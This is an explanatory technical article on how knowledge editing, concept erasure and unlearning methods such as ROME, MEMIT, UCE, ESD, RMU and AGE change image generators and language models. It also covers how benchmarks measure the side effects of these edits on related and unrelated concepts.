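# Ripple Effects of Targeted Edits in Image Models and Language Models

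## How image generators and language models are edited

A targeted edit is meant to change one fact, concept or topic in a trained neural network and leave everything else alone. There are three main kinds. Knowledge editing replaces one stored association with another. Concept erasure stops an image generator from depicting a given thing or style. Unlearning makes a model behave as if it lacked some body of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

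The alternative to editing a model is to clean its training data and train again, which is expensive and can leave much of the unwanted content in the model's output. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Training version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit pictures took 150,000 hours of GPU time. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

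A developer may want an image generator that can draw horses to stop drawing them. Given the prompt "a horse in a meadow", the edited model should draw the meadow without the horse, and its output for "a cow in a meadow" should stay the same. Similarly, a language model may still complete "this footballer is a citizen of" with "Brazil" after the player has become Portuguese. The developer wants the edited model to answer "Portugal" without changing its answers about other footballers.

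Each network has hundreds of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and each weight helps compute a great many outputs. Neither network has a separate entry for horses or for the footballer that a developer could overwrite. An edit therefore usually affects more than its target, so it matters which weights a method changes and how.

### Inside an image generator

Developers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and training a network to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and, over many steps, predicts the noise and removes some of it until a picture is left.

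Much of the erasure literature uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its test model. Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, called an embedding, that also reflects the words before it. A denoising network then removes noise step by step from a compressed form of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels.

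The prompt steers the picture through the denoising network's cross-attention layers. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the computation. Each layer multiplies every text embedding by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which gives each token an attention key and an attention value. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query. The layer compares the queries with the attention keys and returns, for every region, a weighted average of the attention values:

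$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, $m$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns match scores into weights that add up to one. A region where a horse's head is taking shape matches the token "horse" strongly, so it receives mostly the value of "horse", which pushes the region further toward a horse. The two matrices that produce the keys and values act only on the text, regardless of the image at that step, so they are a convenient place to change what a word means visually. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 they make up 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters, over 16 layers. Newer generators vary in design, but *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on a successor method, still describes cross-attention as a basic building block of many leading ones.

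But much of what the network has learned about horses is stored elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which relates regions of the image to one another, contributed to it in both pictures.

Generation also relies on classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampling program amplifies the difference between the two predictions. That difference points roughly toward the concept in the prompt, so reversing it can be used to erase the concept.

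### Inside a language model

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text. It gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. The feed-forward block (often called an "MLP") then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the original vector. In both language models and image generators, an activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input.

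Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. The usual account of what they do comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In this account, each row of the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern among every key's fragments. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

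In the same experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual pair, so the output was a blend of pairs rather than a single retrieved entry.

Most work on editing uses a coarser picture, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the whole second matrix as one store. Any linear layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix to produce an output vector, and one can regard the input as a key and the output as the value it retrieves. For the footballer, the key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of his name. The value is the vector that comes out, which encodes his association with Brazil and much else about him.

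Editing uses "key" and "value" in this sense, which differs from their meaning in attention. When a cross-attention layer is edited, the key is the text embedding, and the value is the output that $W_K$ or $W_V$ produces from it.

Training uses gradients to set the weights. The gradient of an error contains one number per weight, which tells how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, then computes the gradient again. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure briefly to an already trained model. Roughly, an activation describes what the network computes for an input, while a gradient describes which weights would have to change for it to compute something else.

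### The main editing methods

**Rewriting a linear layer in one calculation.** If a linear layer's matrix is treated as a store of keys and values, a developer can solve directly for a new matrix that retrieves a different value for one key and changes the values for other keys as little as possible. This solution is called "closed-form" because it comes from a single formula instead of the many small steps of training.

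ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes one fact in one feed-forward block of a language model. To change the footballer's nationality to Portuguese, it computes the key by averaging the activation at the end of his name over a set of texts with random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model output "Portugal", and writes the key and value into the matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which does the same for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

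TIME, from Orgad and colleagues, rewrites an image model's cross-attention matrices so that a vague prompt retrieves what a more specific one retrieved before. After an edit from "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses", the model draws roses blue by default. The calculation takes under half a second. UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) present in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edits many concepts together and lets the developer list others whose outputs should stay the same. To erase an artist's style, UCE makes the artist's name retrieve what the word "art" retrieves. To erase the horse, a developer might use "animal" as the replacement.

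*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applies a ROME-style edit to one feed-forward block in the text encoder and leaves the downstream denoising network unchanged. For example, the edit can make "the President of the United States" yield an embedding close to that of a different person.

**Fine-tuning toward a substitute output.** ESD, the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept to be erased. A frozen copy of the image generator predicts the noise once with the prompt "horse" and once with no prompt. The program then computes a target by starting from the unprompted prediction and moving away from the "horse" prediction. Fine-tuning trains the edited model to output that target whenever the prompt contains "horse". The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that users request by name, such as an artist's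 style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which studies erasure in newer and faster generators, describes the ESD objective as the main erasure term in many fine-tuning methods.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models with a method called ELM. ELM runs the original model on text about a topic such as bioweapons under two introductions, one attributing the text to an expert and the other to a novice. It then fine-tunes the model to favour the next words that the novice introduction makes more likely. The fine-tuning acts through small matrices added to the early layers, and a second training term keeps the model's predictions on other text stable.

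**Disturbing the activations.** RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, disrupts a model's internal activations instead of training it toward a target output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It uses a forget set of text representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. RMU fine-tunes a few consecutive layers until text from the forget set produces activations close to a random vector, while text from the retain set still produces its original activations. The later layers then receive little usable information about the forget-set text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so that it gives wrong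 or nonsensical answers.

A developer can also steer a model each time it runs, without changing its weights. In image generators, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts push every denoising step away from an unwanted concept. In language models, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into many separate features, and holds the features tied to the unwanted topic at a fixed level. Such interventions are easy to undo, which is useful for experiments but makes them weak safeguards, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

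### Choosing where to edit

Any method that changes weights must include a choice of which ones to change. For ROME and MEMIT, that choice came from causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenter records all the activations. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run repeats the corruption but restores the clean activation at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

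Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks mattered much more than attention at that position (peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points), so ROME edits a feed-forward block in the middle of the network. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of the larger model GPT-J, based on a similar analysis.

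Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found a different distribution of knowledge. In the denoising network, knowledge of objects, styles, colours and actions was spread over many layers, with a different set of layers for each, and the cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant. In the text encoder, they found only one important site, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject.

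Edits do not reliably work best where tracing finds the knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were if anything slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%.

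The image results also show that a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the network stores the fact there. TIME edits cross-attention, which Basu and colleagues found mostly unimportant, yet an automatic classifier recognised the new attribute in 88% of images for the edited prompt. ReFACT edits feed-forward blocks well above the text encoder's only causal site and reaches 98% on the same kind of test. The edit may override, at that layer, information that the network stores in several places.

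### Methods that crossed between the two fields

Research on editing image generators and research on editing language models have borrowed from each other. ROME's way of inserting a key and a value builds on a 2020 method by David Bau and others for editing a generative image network. ReFACT then adapted ROME for image generators. Orgad and colleagues scored TIME on efficacy, generality and specificity, three measures they took from language-model editing. Gandikota and colleagues show that UCE's formula contains those of TIME and MEMIT as special cases. ELM, a language-model method, takes its inspiration from ESD, an image method. Several researchers have worked in both fields, most often Bau and Yonatan Belinkov.

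This shared origin makes it harder to compare how edits spread. If ROME and UCE both disturb concepts close to their targets, this may be because image generators and language models organise related concepts in similar ways. It may also be because the two methods solve nearly the same equation, and would disturb nearby keys in any network that contains a linear layer. Fine-tuning methods such as ESD and RMU do not use that equation, so if they cause the same pattern of damage, that is better evidence about the networks themselves.

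## What counts as a ripple effect

Researchers use "ripple effect" for different things, which also makes it difficult to compare how edits spread. In knowledge editing, it usually means the further changes that should follow from an edit, while in unlearning and concept erasure it usually means harm. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), for example, uses it for damage to objects and artworks that look similar to an erased concept. In the broadest sense, a ripple effect is any change, wanted or unwanted, that an edit causes beyond its target.

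### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Some changes beyond the target follow logically from the edit. If a developer edits a language model to name a different mother for a person, the model should also name that mother's other children as the person's siblings. If a developer erases "vehicle" from an image generator, cars should disappear too, because every car is a vehicle. An edit that doesn't produce these entailed changes is incomplete.

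Collateral damage is a change to something that should have stayed the same. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) shows that after several methods erased "blue couch" from Stable Diffusion, the edited models could no longer draw a blue chair. For language models, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of weakening a model's knowledge of allergies by removing its knowledge of virology.

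Leakage means that the target survives the edit when a user reaches it through another wording or context. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, found that image generators edited to stop drawing horses may still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack". Similarly, a language model may fail the test questions about a hazardous topic after unlearning but still answer differently worded questions about it. (Saha and colleagues also write of "attribute leakage", which is something else. After an edit erases "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant may produce a blue plant. In the terms used here, that is collateral damage.)

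An edit can also make the whole model worse. When Wang and colleagues erased "horse" with STEREO, a method designed to resist attempts to recover the erased concept, the model's score on unrelated objects such as cacti and jellyfish fell to 27% of its original level. In language models, Rinberg and colleagues found that the unlearning methods TAR and GradDiff lowered accuracy on topics at every distance from the target. An experimenter who tests only closely related concepts can't tell this general degradation from collateral damage.

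### Two definitions of a ripple

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) brought the term into knowledge editing in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They represent each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Rome, country, Italy". An edit $\delta$ replaces the object or adds a new one. Its ripple effect, $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, is the set of other facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's "severity". Moving Rome to France would be a severe edit because it would also change the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling would affect far fewer facts.

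The RippleEdits benchmark tests facts up to two links away from the subject or object of an edit. Most of its criteria test for changes that should happen. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also treat Prince as that person's sibling. It should be able to name the new sibling's profession, and should give the same answer when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Two other criteria test what should stay the same, such as Prince's existing siblings. An edit that spreads further along these links scores higher on the tests of required change.

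Even here, what follows from an edit is not always clear. Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same when he gains a sibling. But one of their rules for generating tests assumes that siblings share a mother, and by that rule Prince should acquire the new sibling's mother. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that the editing problem itself needs a more precise definition. It uses an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, as the standard for what a model should believe after an edit.

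Rinberg and colleagues define a ripple effect as any unintended change to semantically related knowledge, whether or not a formal relation connects that knowledge to the target. They give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training data. Unlearning one may suppress knowledge of the other, even if their work is unrelated and no logical rule connects them.

Their basic measure is the knowledge-delta. For an original model $\theta$, an edited model $\theta'$ and a concept $c$, it is

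$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

Here $U$ measures performance, in practice as the share of multiple-choice questions about $c$ that the model answers correctly. If the original model answers 70% of questions about vaccines correctly and the edited model answers 55%, the knowledge-delta for vaccines is 15 percentage points. A negative value would mean the model had improved.

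The ripple curve then gives the average knowledge-delta at each distance $x$ from the target $c$:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\big]$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between concepts. A curve that starts high and falls toward zero means that the edit mostly affected the target's surroundings, while a curve that stays high suggests general degradation. Because each point is an average, gains on some concepts can hide losses on others.

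A smaller ripple is usually better under this definition, but someone removing knowledge of bioweapons wants to remove a whole cluster of related facts. The delta should then be large close to the target and small far from it. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how quickly it should fall in between.

The two definitions can classify the same change in opposite ways. Suppose a developer edits a model to change the footballer's citizenship from Brazilian to Portuguese, and the model then changes its answer about his country's currency from the real to the euro. Cohen and colleagues would count this as a success. A knowledge-delta calculated with the old answer key would count it as a loss, because the original model gave the listed answer and the edited model did not. With an updated key, it would count as an improvement. The formula therefore works for knowledge editing only if someone has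 already decided which answers should change.

### Why scores from the two fields are hard to compare

Editing one fact logically requires many others to change because facts about people and places are connected by rules. For example, if a city is in a region and the region is in a country, then the city is in that country. Erasing a concept from an image generator logically requires almost no other changes, because it doesn't replace one claim about the world with another. Removing horses, for instance, makes nothing false about donkeys or saddles. The main exceptions are other names for the concept and things that fall under it, such as cars under "vehicle".

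Some researchers edit facts in image generators, but their tests cover few entailments. In *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) include an edit that makes Tim Cook the president of the United States. Their formal goal is for every paraphrase of "the president of the United States" to give the picture that "Tim Cook" would give, and for all other prompts to give the same picture as before. They test paraphrases, new scenes and combinations of two edits, and check that the country's flag and currency stay the same, but they do not test further consequences, such as who the president's relatives are.

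Unlearning falls somewhere in between. Removing a fact makes no other fact false, but the remaining facts may still imply it. If a model no longer recalls who someone's mother is, it may be able to work this out from the person's siblings. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts a fact $k$ as deeply unlearned only if

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U_k,\ R)$$

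In this formula, $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of all facts stored in the model before the removal, $U_k$ is the set of facts that the method removed, $R$ is a set of logical rules, and $\Omega$ gives everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. By this standard, the method often has to remove other facts besides the target. Logic does not determine which ones, because removing any fact that a derivation depends on is enough to block it.

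These differences make it misleading to compare scores directly. An unedited image generator would score perfectly on preserving neighbours, whereas an unedited language model would fail most of the RippleEdits tests of required change. A low score for neighbour preservation means that an edit spread too far, but a low score on RippleEdits often means that it did not spread far enough, which Cohen and colleagues found to be common.

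It is fairer to compare image results only with language tests of what should stay the same, and those tests have to check similar things. Testing whether an image model can still draw a donkey after "horse" is erased is closest to testing whether a language model still knows one footballer's citizenship after a fact about another footballer is edited. RippleEdits checks other facts about the same person, and Cohen and colleagues leave tests on other people to earlier benchmarks.

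### Telling selective harm from general decline

To find out whether an edit mainly harms related concepts, Wang and colleagues also test unrelated ones as controls. They generate images of each concept before and after the edit and use a classifier to count how many it recognises. Neighbour preservation (NP) is the count after the edit as a percentage of the count before, averaged over the neighbours. Control preservation (CP) is the same figure for the controls. The difference is

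$$\text{DamageGap} = CP - NP = (100 - NP) - (100 - CP)$$

or damage to neighbours minus damage to controls. A large positive gap means selective harm. A gap near zero means that the edit affected both groups equally, which could mean no damage at all or severe damage everywhere.

The results for "horse" show why the gap is not enough by itself:

| Method | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved | DamageGap |
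|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 81.1% | 97.0% | 15.9 points |
| STEREO | 14.7% | 27.0% | 12.3 points |

STEREO has the smaller gap only because it also ruined most of the controls. This was unusual even for STEREO, which preserved 64% to 96% of control performance when Wang and colleagues erased their other four main targets.

The choice of controls and neighbours also affects how selective the harm appears. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured harm with a subtraction of the same form as the knowledge-delta, using the share of 500 images in which a classifier recognised each concept. Two of their 25 concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote", declined after almost any erasure. The original model had drawn them recognisably only about 60% of the time. Using such fragile concepts as controls would make an edit seem to cause more general decline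 than it did, while including them among the neighbours would make the harm seem more selective.

A ripple curve allows a similar comparison for language models. Rinberg and colleagues rank 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their closeness to each target, and describe those from about rank 500 onward as essentially unrelated. A drop in accuracy on those unrelated articles measures general decline, and any additional drop on articles closer to the target is selective.

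### Which concepts are neighbours?

All these measures depend on which concepts count as close to the target. Cohen and colleagues count logical links between facts. Rinberg and colleagues use text embeddings, comparing Wikipedia articles by the cosine similarity of their vectors or by their rank in a search. Saha and colleagues also use text embeddings, along with a count of attribute changes, in which "red car" is one step from "blue car". Wang and colleagues use activations inside the image generator. They run 50 prompts for each concept, average the cross-attention activations from halfway through denoising, and select the candidates whose averages are closest to the target's.

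**Should erasing "horse" remove foals?** Wang and colleagues count foals, ponies, mares, stallions, donkeys, zebras and mules as neighbours that the edit should preserve. But the first four are horses. A generator that still draws foals still draws horses, so losing foals is better described as an entailed change. Wang and colleagues themselves use "stallion" as a close synonym of "horse" in another experiment.

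Studies differ on whether erasing a concept should also erase its subtypes. The five neighbours that Wang and colleagues found for "dog" are all dogs: puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. After STEREO erased "dog", neighbour preservation was 1.8%, which they describe as the most severe damage in their evaluation. Saha and colleagues require an erasure to remove everything that falls under the target, so by their rule the same result would be an almost complete success.

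The problem also affects how Wang and colleagues measure erasure. Their classifier gives each image one of 65 labels, which include both "dog" and "labrador". If the edited model draws a Labrador in response to "dog" and the classifier labels it "labrador", the image counts as a successful erasure.

The rule of Saha and colleagues is right for a developer who wants no dogs in the output. Bui and colleagues avoid the difficulty by erasing one breed, the English springer, and testing others such as the border collie. Neither breed includes the other, so any loss of border collies is collateral damage. Inclusion also works in only one direction. Erasing "horse" should remove foals, but erasing "foal" should leave adult horses. Cosine similarity cannot represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

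Rinberg and colleagues' search, which uses text embeddings, ranks "Agent Orange (album)" as the closest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange, ahead of "Rainbow Herbicides" in third place. But knowing about the album doesn't help anyone understand the chemical. If unlearning leaves that knowledge intact, the small knowledge-delta at rank 1 may look like leakage when it is the desired result. Finding out whether the two are also close inside a language model would require measuring the model's activations.

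The same rank can also reflect different degrees of relatedness, because some subjects have many more related articles than others. Rinberg and colleagues note that an article at rank 400 may still be relevant to influenza, while one at rank 50 may already be off-topic for the Hadza people of Tanzania. They also asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only at chance level when both were distant. The ranking is therefore better for comparing broad bands than individual positions.

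Text embeddings can also miss relationships that matter inside an image generator. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between their five main targets and other concepts in the T5 text encoder of FLUX, a newer generator. Yet erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX harmed neighbouring concepts much more than control concepts.

Researchers need to define any measure of distance independently of the damage an edit causes. If they defined neighbours as the concepts that an edit harms, the claim that edits harm neighbours would be true by definition. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using activations from the original model. However, they start from a shortlist of ten candidates related to the target by meaning, plus three unrelated controls. A concept with similar activations but no obvious connection in meaning would not be on the list, so their experiments cannot show whether edits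 harm such concepts too.

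## What editing or erasing a concept does to its neighbours in an image generator

Bui and colleagues tested which other concepts degrade when a developer erases one from Stable Diffusion. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 object classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classes form five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), each with one main concept and four neighbours that an image classifier tends to confuse with it before any edit. To choose the neighbours, the researchers generated 500 images of the main concept with the unedited model and noted which other classes were among the classifier's ten best guesses. For the English springer, the classifier listed "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of the 500 images but "border collie" for only 39.

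The researchers then erased one concept at a time by training the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt. After each erasure, they counted how many images of each concept had the correct label among the classifier's top five predictions. They arranged the drops in these counts in a matrix, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each tested one.

### Damage falls mostly on close relatives

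After "English springer" was erased, the classifier no longer found the breed in any image. The scores of the four related breeds also fell sharply, while those of most vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. The other groups showed the same pattern. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity", none of which has a relative in NetFive, had little effect on most of the set.

The exceptions were the two fragile concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for a church bell). When the researchers counted only the classifier's first guess, accuracy for "oboe" fell by more than 30 percentage points whichever concept they erased, probably because a small disturbance can spoil a picture that the model already draws unreliably. One of the unedited model's failed attempts at an oboe shows a man and no instrument. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were "bell cote"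 and "projector", so fragility depends on what each model has learned.

The matrix is also asymmetric, since erasing concept A can lower the score for B by a different amount than erasing B lowers the score for A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't fully account for this. Some asymmetry would arise even if similarity were the main cause, because a fragile concept declines after almost any erasure, while a sturdier one declines only after a related concept is erased.

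Damage spreads further when a developer erases several concepts together than in these single erasures. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues used ten easily recognised classes with little in common, including churches, golf balls, parachutes and garbage trucks. After ESD erased five of them, the classifier found the other five in only 56% of their images, down from 98%. After UCE, the figure was 50%.

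### Why the substitute matters

Bui and colleagues compared seven substitutes that the model could draw in place of each group's main concept: a synonym, two close relatives, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Synonyms did the least harm to other concepts but were also the worst at erasing the target. A model that has "garbage truck" replaced with "waste collection vehicle" still draws garbage trucks. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. Replacing "English springer" with the broader category "dog" still harmed related breeds, and broad substitutes erased some targets slightly less well. The best compromise in all five groups was a close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. Bui and colleagues suggest that a close relative requires a smaller change to the model's parameters.

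Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a substitute while it fine-tunes the model. In slightly simplified notation, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{c_e}\ \max_{c_t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $c_t$ is the substitute, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ are the noise predictions of the original and edited models. Training makes both terms small, so that the target's name produces the substitute and the substitute stays the same. AGE, however, searches for the substitute that makes the terms largest. This rules out synonyms, which would make the first term small from the start. The second term is largest for the concepts that the edit disturbs most, which the matrix suggests are the target's neighbours.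 In practice, AGE uses a learned blend of concepts drawn from the 100 whose text embeddings are closest to the target's.

In the experiment that used AGE to erase five of ten classes, the other five stayed recognisable in 96% of their images, and the classifier's top five predictions omitted the erased class in 96% of the images generated for it. Erasure was less reliable when the candidate substitutes came from a ChatGPT list of objects resembling each target. AGE preserved the other classes just as well, but its erasure rate fell to 42%. For "church", it selected substitutes such as "chapel" and "shrine", which still produced images of churches.

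When the researchers erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once, AGE with a hand-picked list of candidates kept related instruments such as guitars and cellos recognisable in 85% of images, compared with 33% for ESD. However, the classifier still found the erased buildings in 75% of their images after AGE, compared with 39% after ESD. UCE removed every target but left almost nothing else recognisable.

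### Relatives, companions and subtypes

NetFive covers only neighbours that look alike. *Erasing More Than Intended?* introduces EraseBench, a benchmark with over 100 concepts and four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cats and tigers), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), pairs that people often mention together (sun and moon, lock and key), and pairs labelled "subset-superset". Most of the examples in the last group are members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies.

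The researchers tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. MACE trains a small add-on module for each concept and merges the modules into the cross-attention weights. Receler and AdvUnlearn train against adversarial prompts, which are worded to bring the erased concept back. The table shows how often CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised the neighbouring concepts.

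| Relation to the target | Before erasure | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Artist with a similar style | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Same category | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Often mentioned together | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

The damage to artists' styles was severe, perhaps because two styles differ less than two animals do. UCE did much less damage, with 82.7% for similar-looking objects and 86.1% for pairs. But it erased targets less effectively, and CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8% of images in the tests of similar-looking objects.

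The results for pairs suggest that relations other than visual likeness also matter. A key looks little like a lock, yet erasing "lock" lowered recognition of keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method. Erasing "cup" lowered recognition of saucers less, from 87% to between 68% and 80%. Saha and colleagues found greater damage to wine glasses, which look more like cups. Four methods reduced recognisable cups from about 92% of images to around 10% or less, and recognisable wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 48%. The two studies used different prompts, so the contrast between saucers and wine glasses is only suggestive.

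An edit can damage neighbouring concepts without fully erasing its target. In EraseBench, erasing "cat" with ESD lowered recognition of panthers, which should have been preserved, from 84% to 42%. Recognition of British Shorthairs, which are cats and should have been erased, fell from 90% to 47%. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", CLIP recognised cats in 19% of images generated from the prompt "cat" but kittens in 87% of those generated from "kitten".

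Subtypes survive even more often when the target is a broad category. Saha and colleagues grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 categories and erased each category by name with six methods. After they erased "vehicle", CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images generated from prompts such as "car" or "red car", almost the same as before the edit. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left this figure above 80%. Kitchen and indoor objects survived least often, at 57% to 66%.

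Wang and colleagues found the opposite for "dog", but they used STEREO, an unusually aggressive method, and tested breeds whose activations were close to the target's. Saha and colleagues chose subtypes by category alone. Perhaps an edit reaches a subtype when the model responds similarly to the subtype's name and the target's, whatever the logical relation between them.

A developer can try to protect neighbours by listing them in a "retain set" of concepts to preserve. When the EraseBench researchers erased "cat" and put tigers, panthers and similar animals in the retain set, these animals were damaged less, but cats began to reappear. This would be expected if cats and tigers share structure, because preserving tigers would then preserve part of what produces cats. Distortions also remained, and adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats to the retain set did not prevent them.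 Erasing a target together with its synonyms worked better than erasing it alone, raising the score for freedom from visible distortion among similar-looking neighbours from 71.9% to 78.3%.

### Damage that appears in combinations

On simple prompts, most unrelated objects survive a single erasure. After each of the five EraseBench methods erased "cat", CLIP still recognised houses and hot-air balloons in every image. Saha and colleagues, however, report much wider losses. CLIP's average recognition rate for everything an edit should have preserved fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Concepts close to the target lost more, but it is hard to attribute such a large average drop to them alone.

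Their prompts may explain part of the difference. Each object appears in 64 prompts, and 63 of these specify a size, colour or material, as in "a small red wooden car". Drawing an object with the right attributes is harder than drawing the object alone, so an edit can disrupt it in more ways. For example, after methods erased "green broccoli", the edited models could no longer draw a green handbag.

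Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, using prompts that pair an erased target with another object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Even the unedited model gave the target's attribute to the other object in 35% of images. After erasure, that share rose by 17 to 26 percentage points. Attention maps showed "wooden" shifting from where the bench would have been to the bird, and the edited model drew a wooden bird.

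In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had removed nudity. They used harmless prompts to test combinations unrelated to nudity, involving colours, textures, positions and numbers. They also ran 12 of the versions on GenEval, a benchmark that scores single objects separately from combinations. In nine of the 12, the score for drawing a single object stayed within about 3% of its original level, while the score for drawing two objects together fell by 2% to 43%. The other three largely lost the ability to draw even single objects.

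Object positioning appeared to decline most, but the percentage loss can mislead because the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of GenEval images, so a drop to 1.0% counts as a 69% loss. The results for two objects, which start from 35%, are better evidence.

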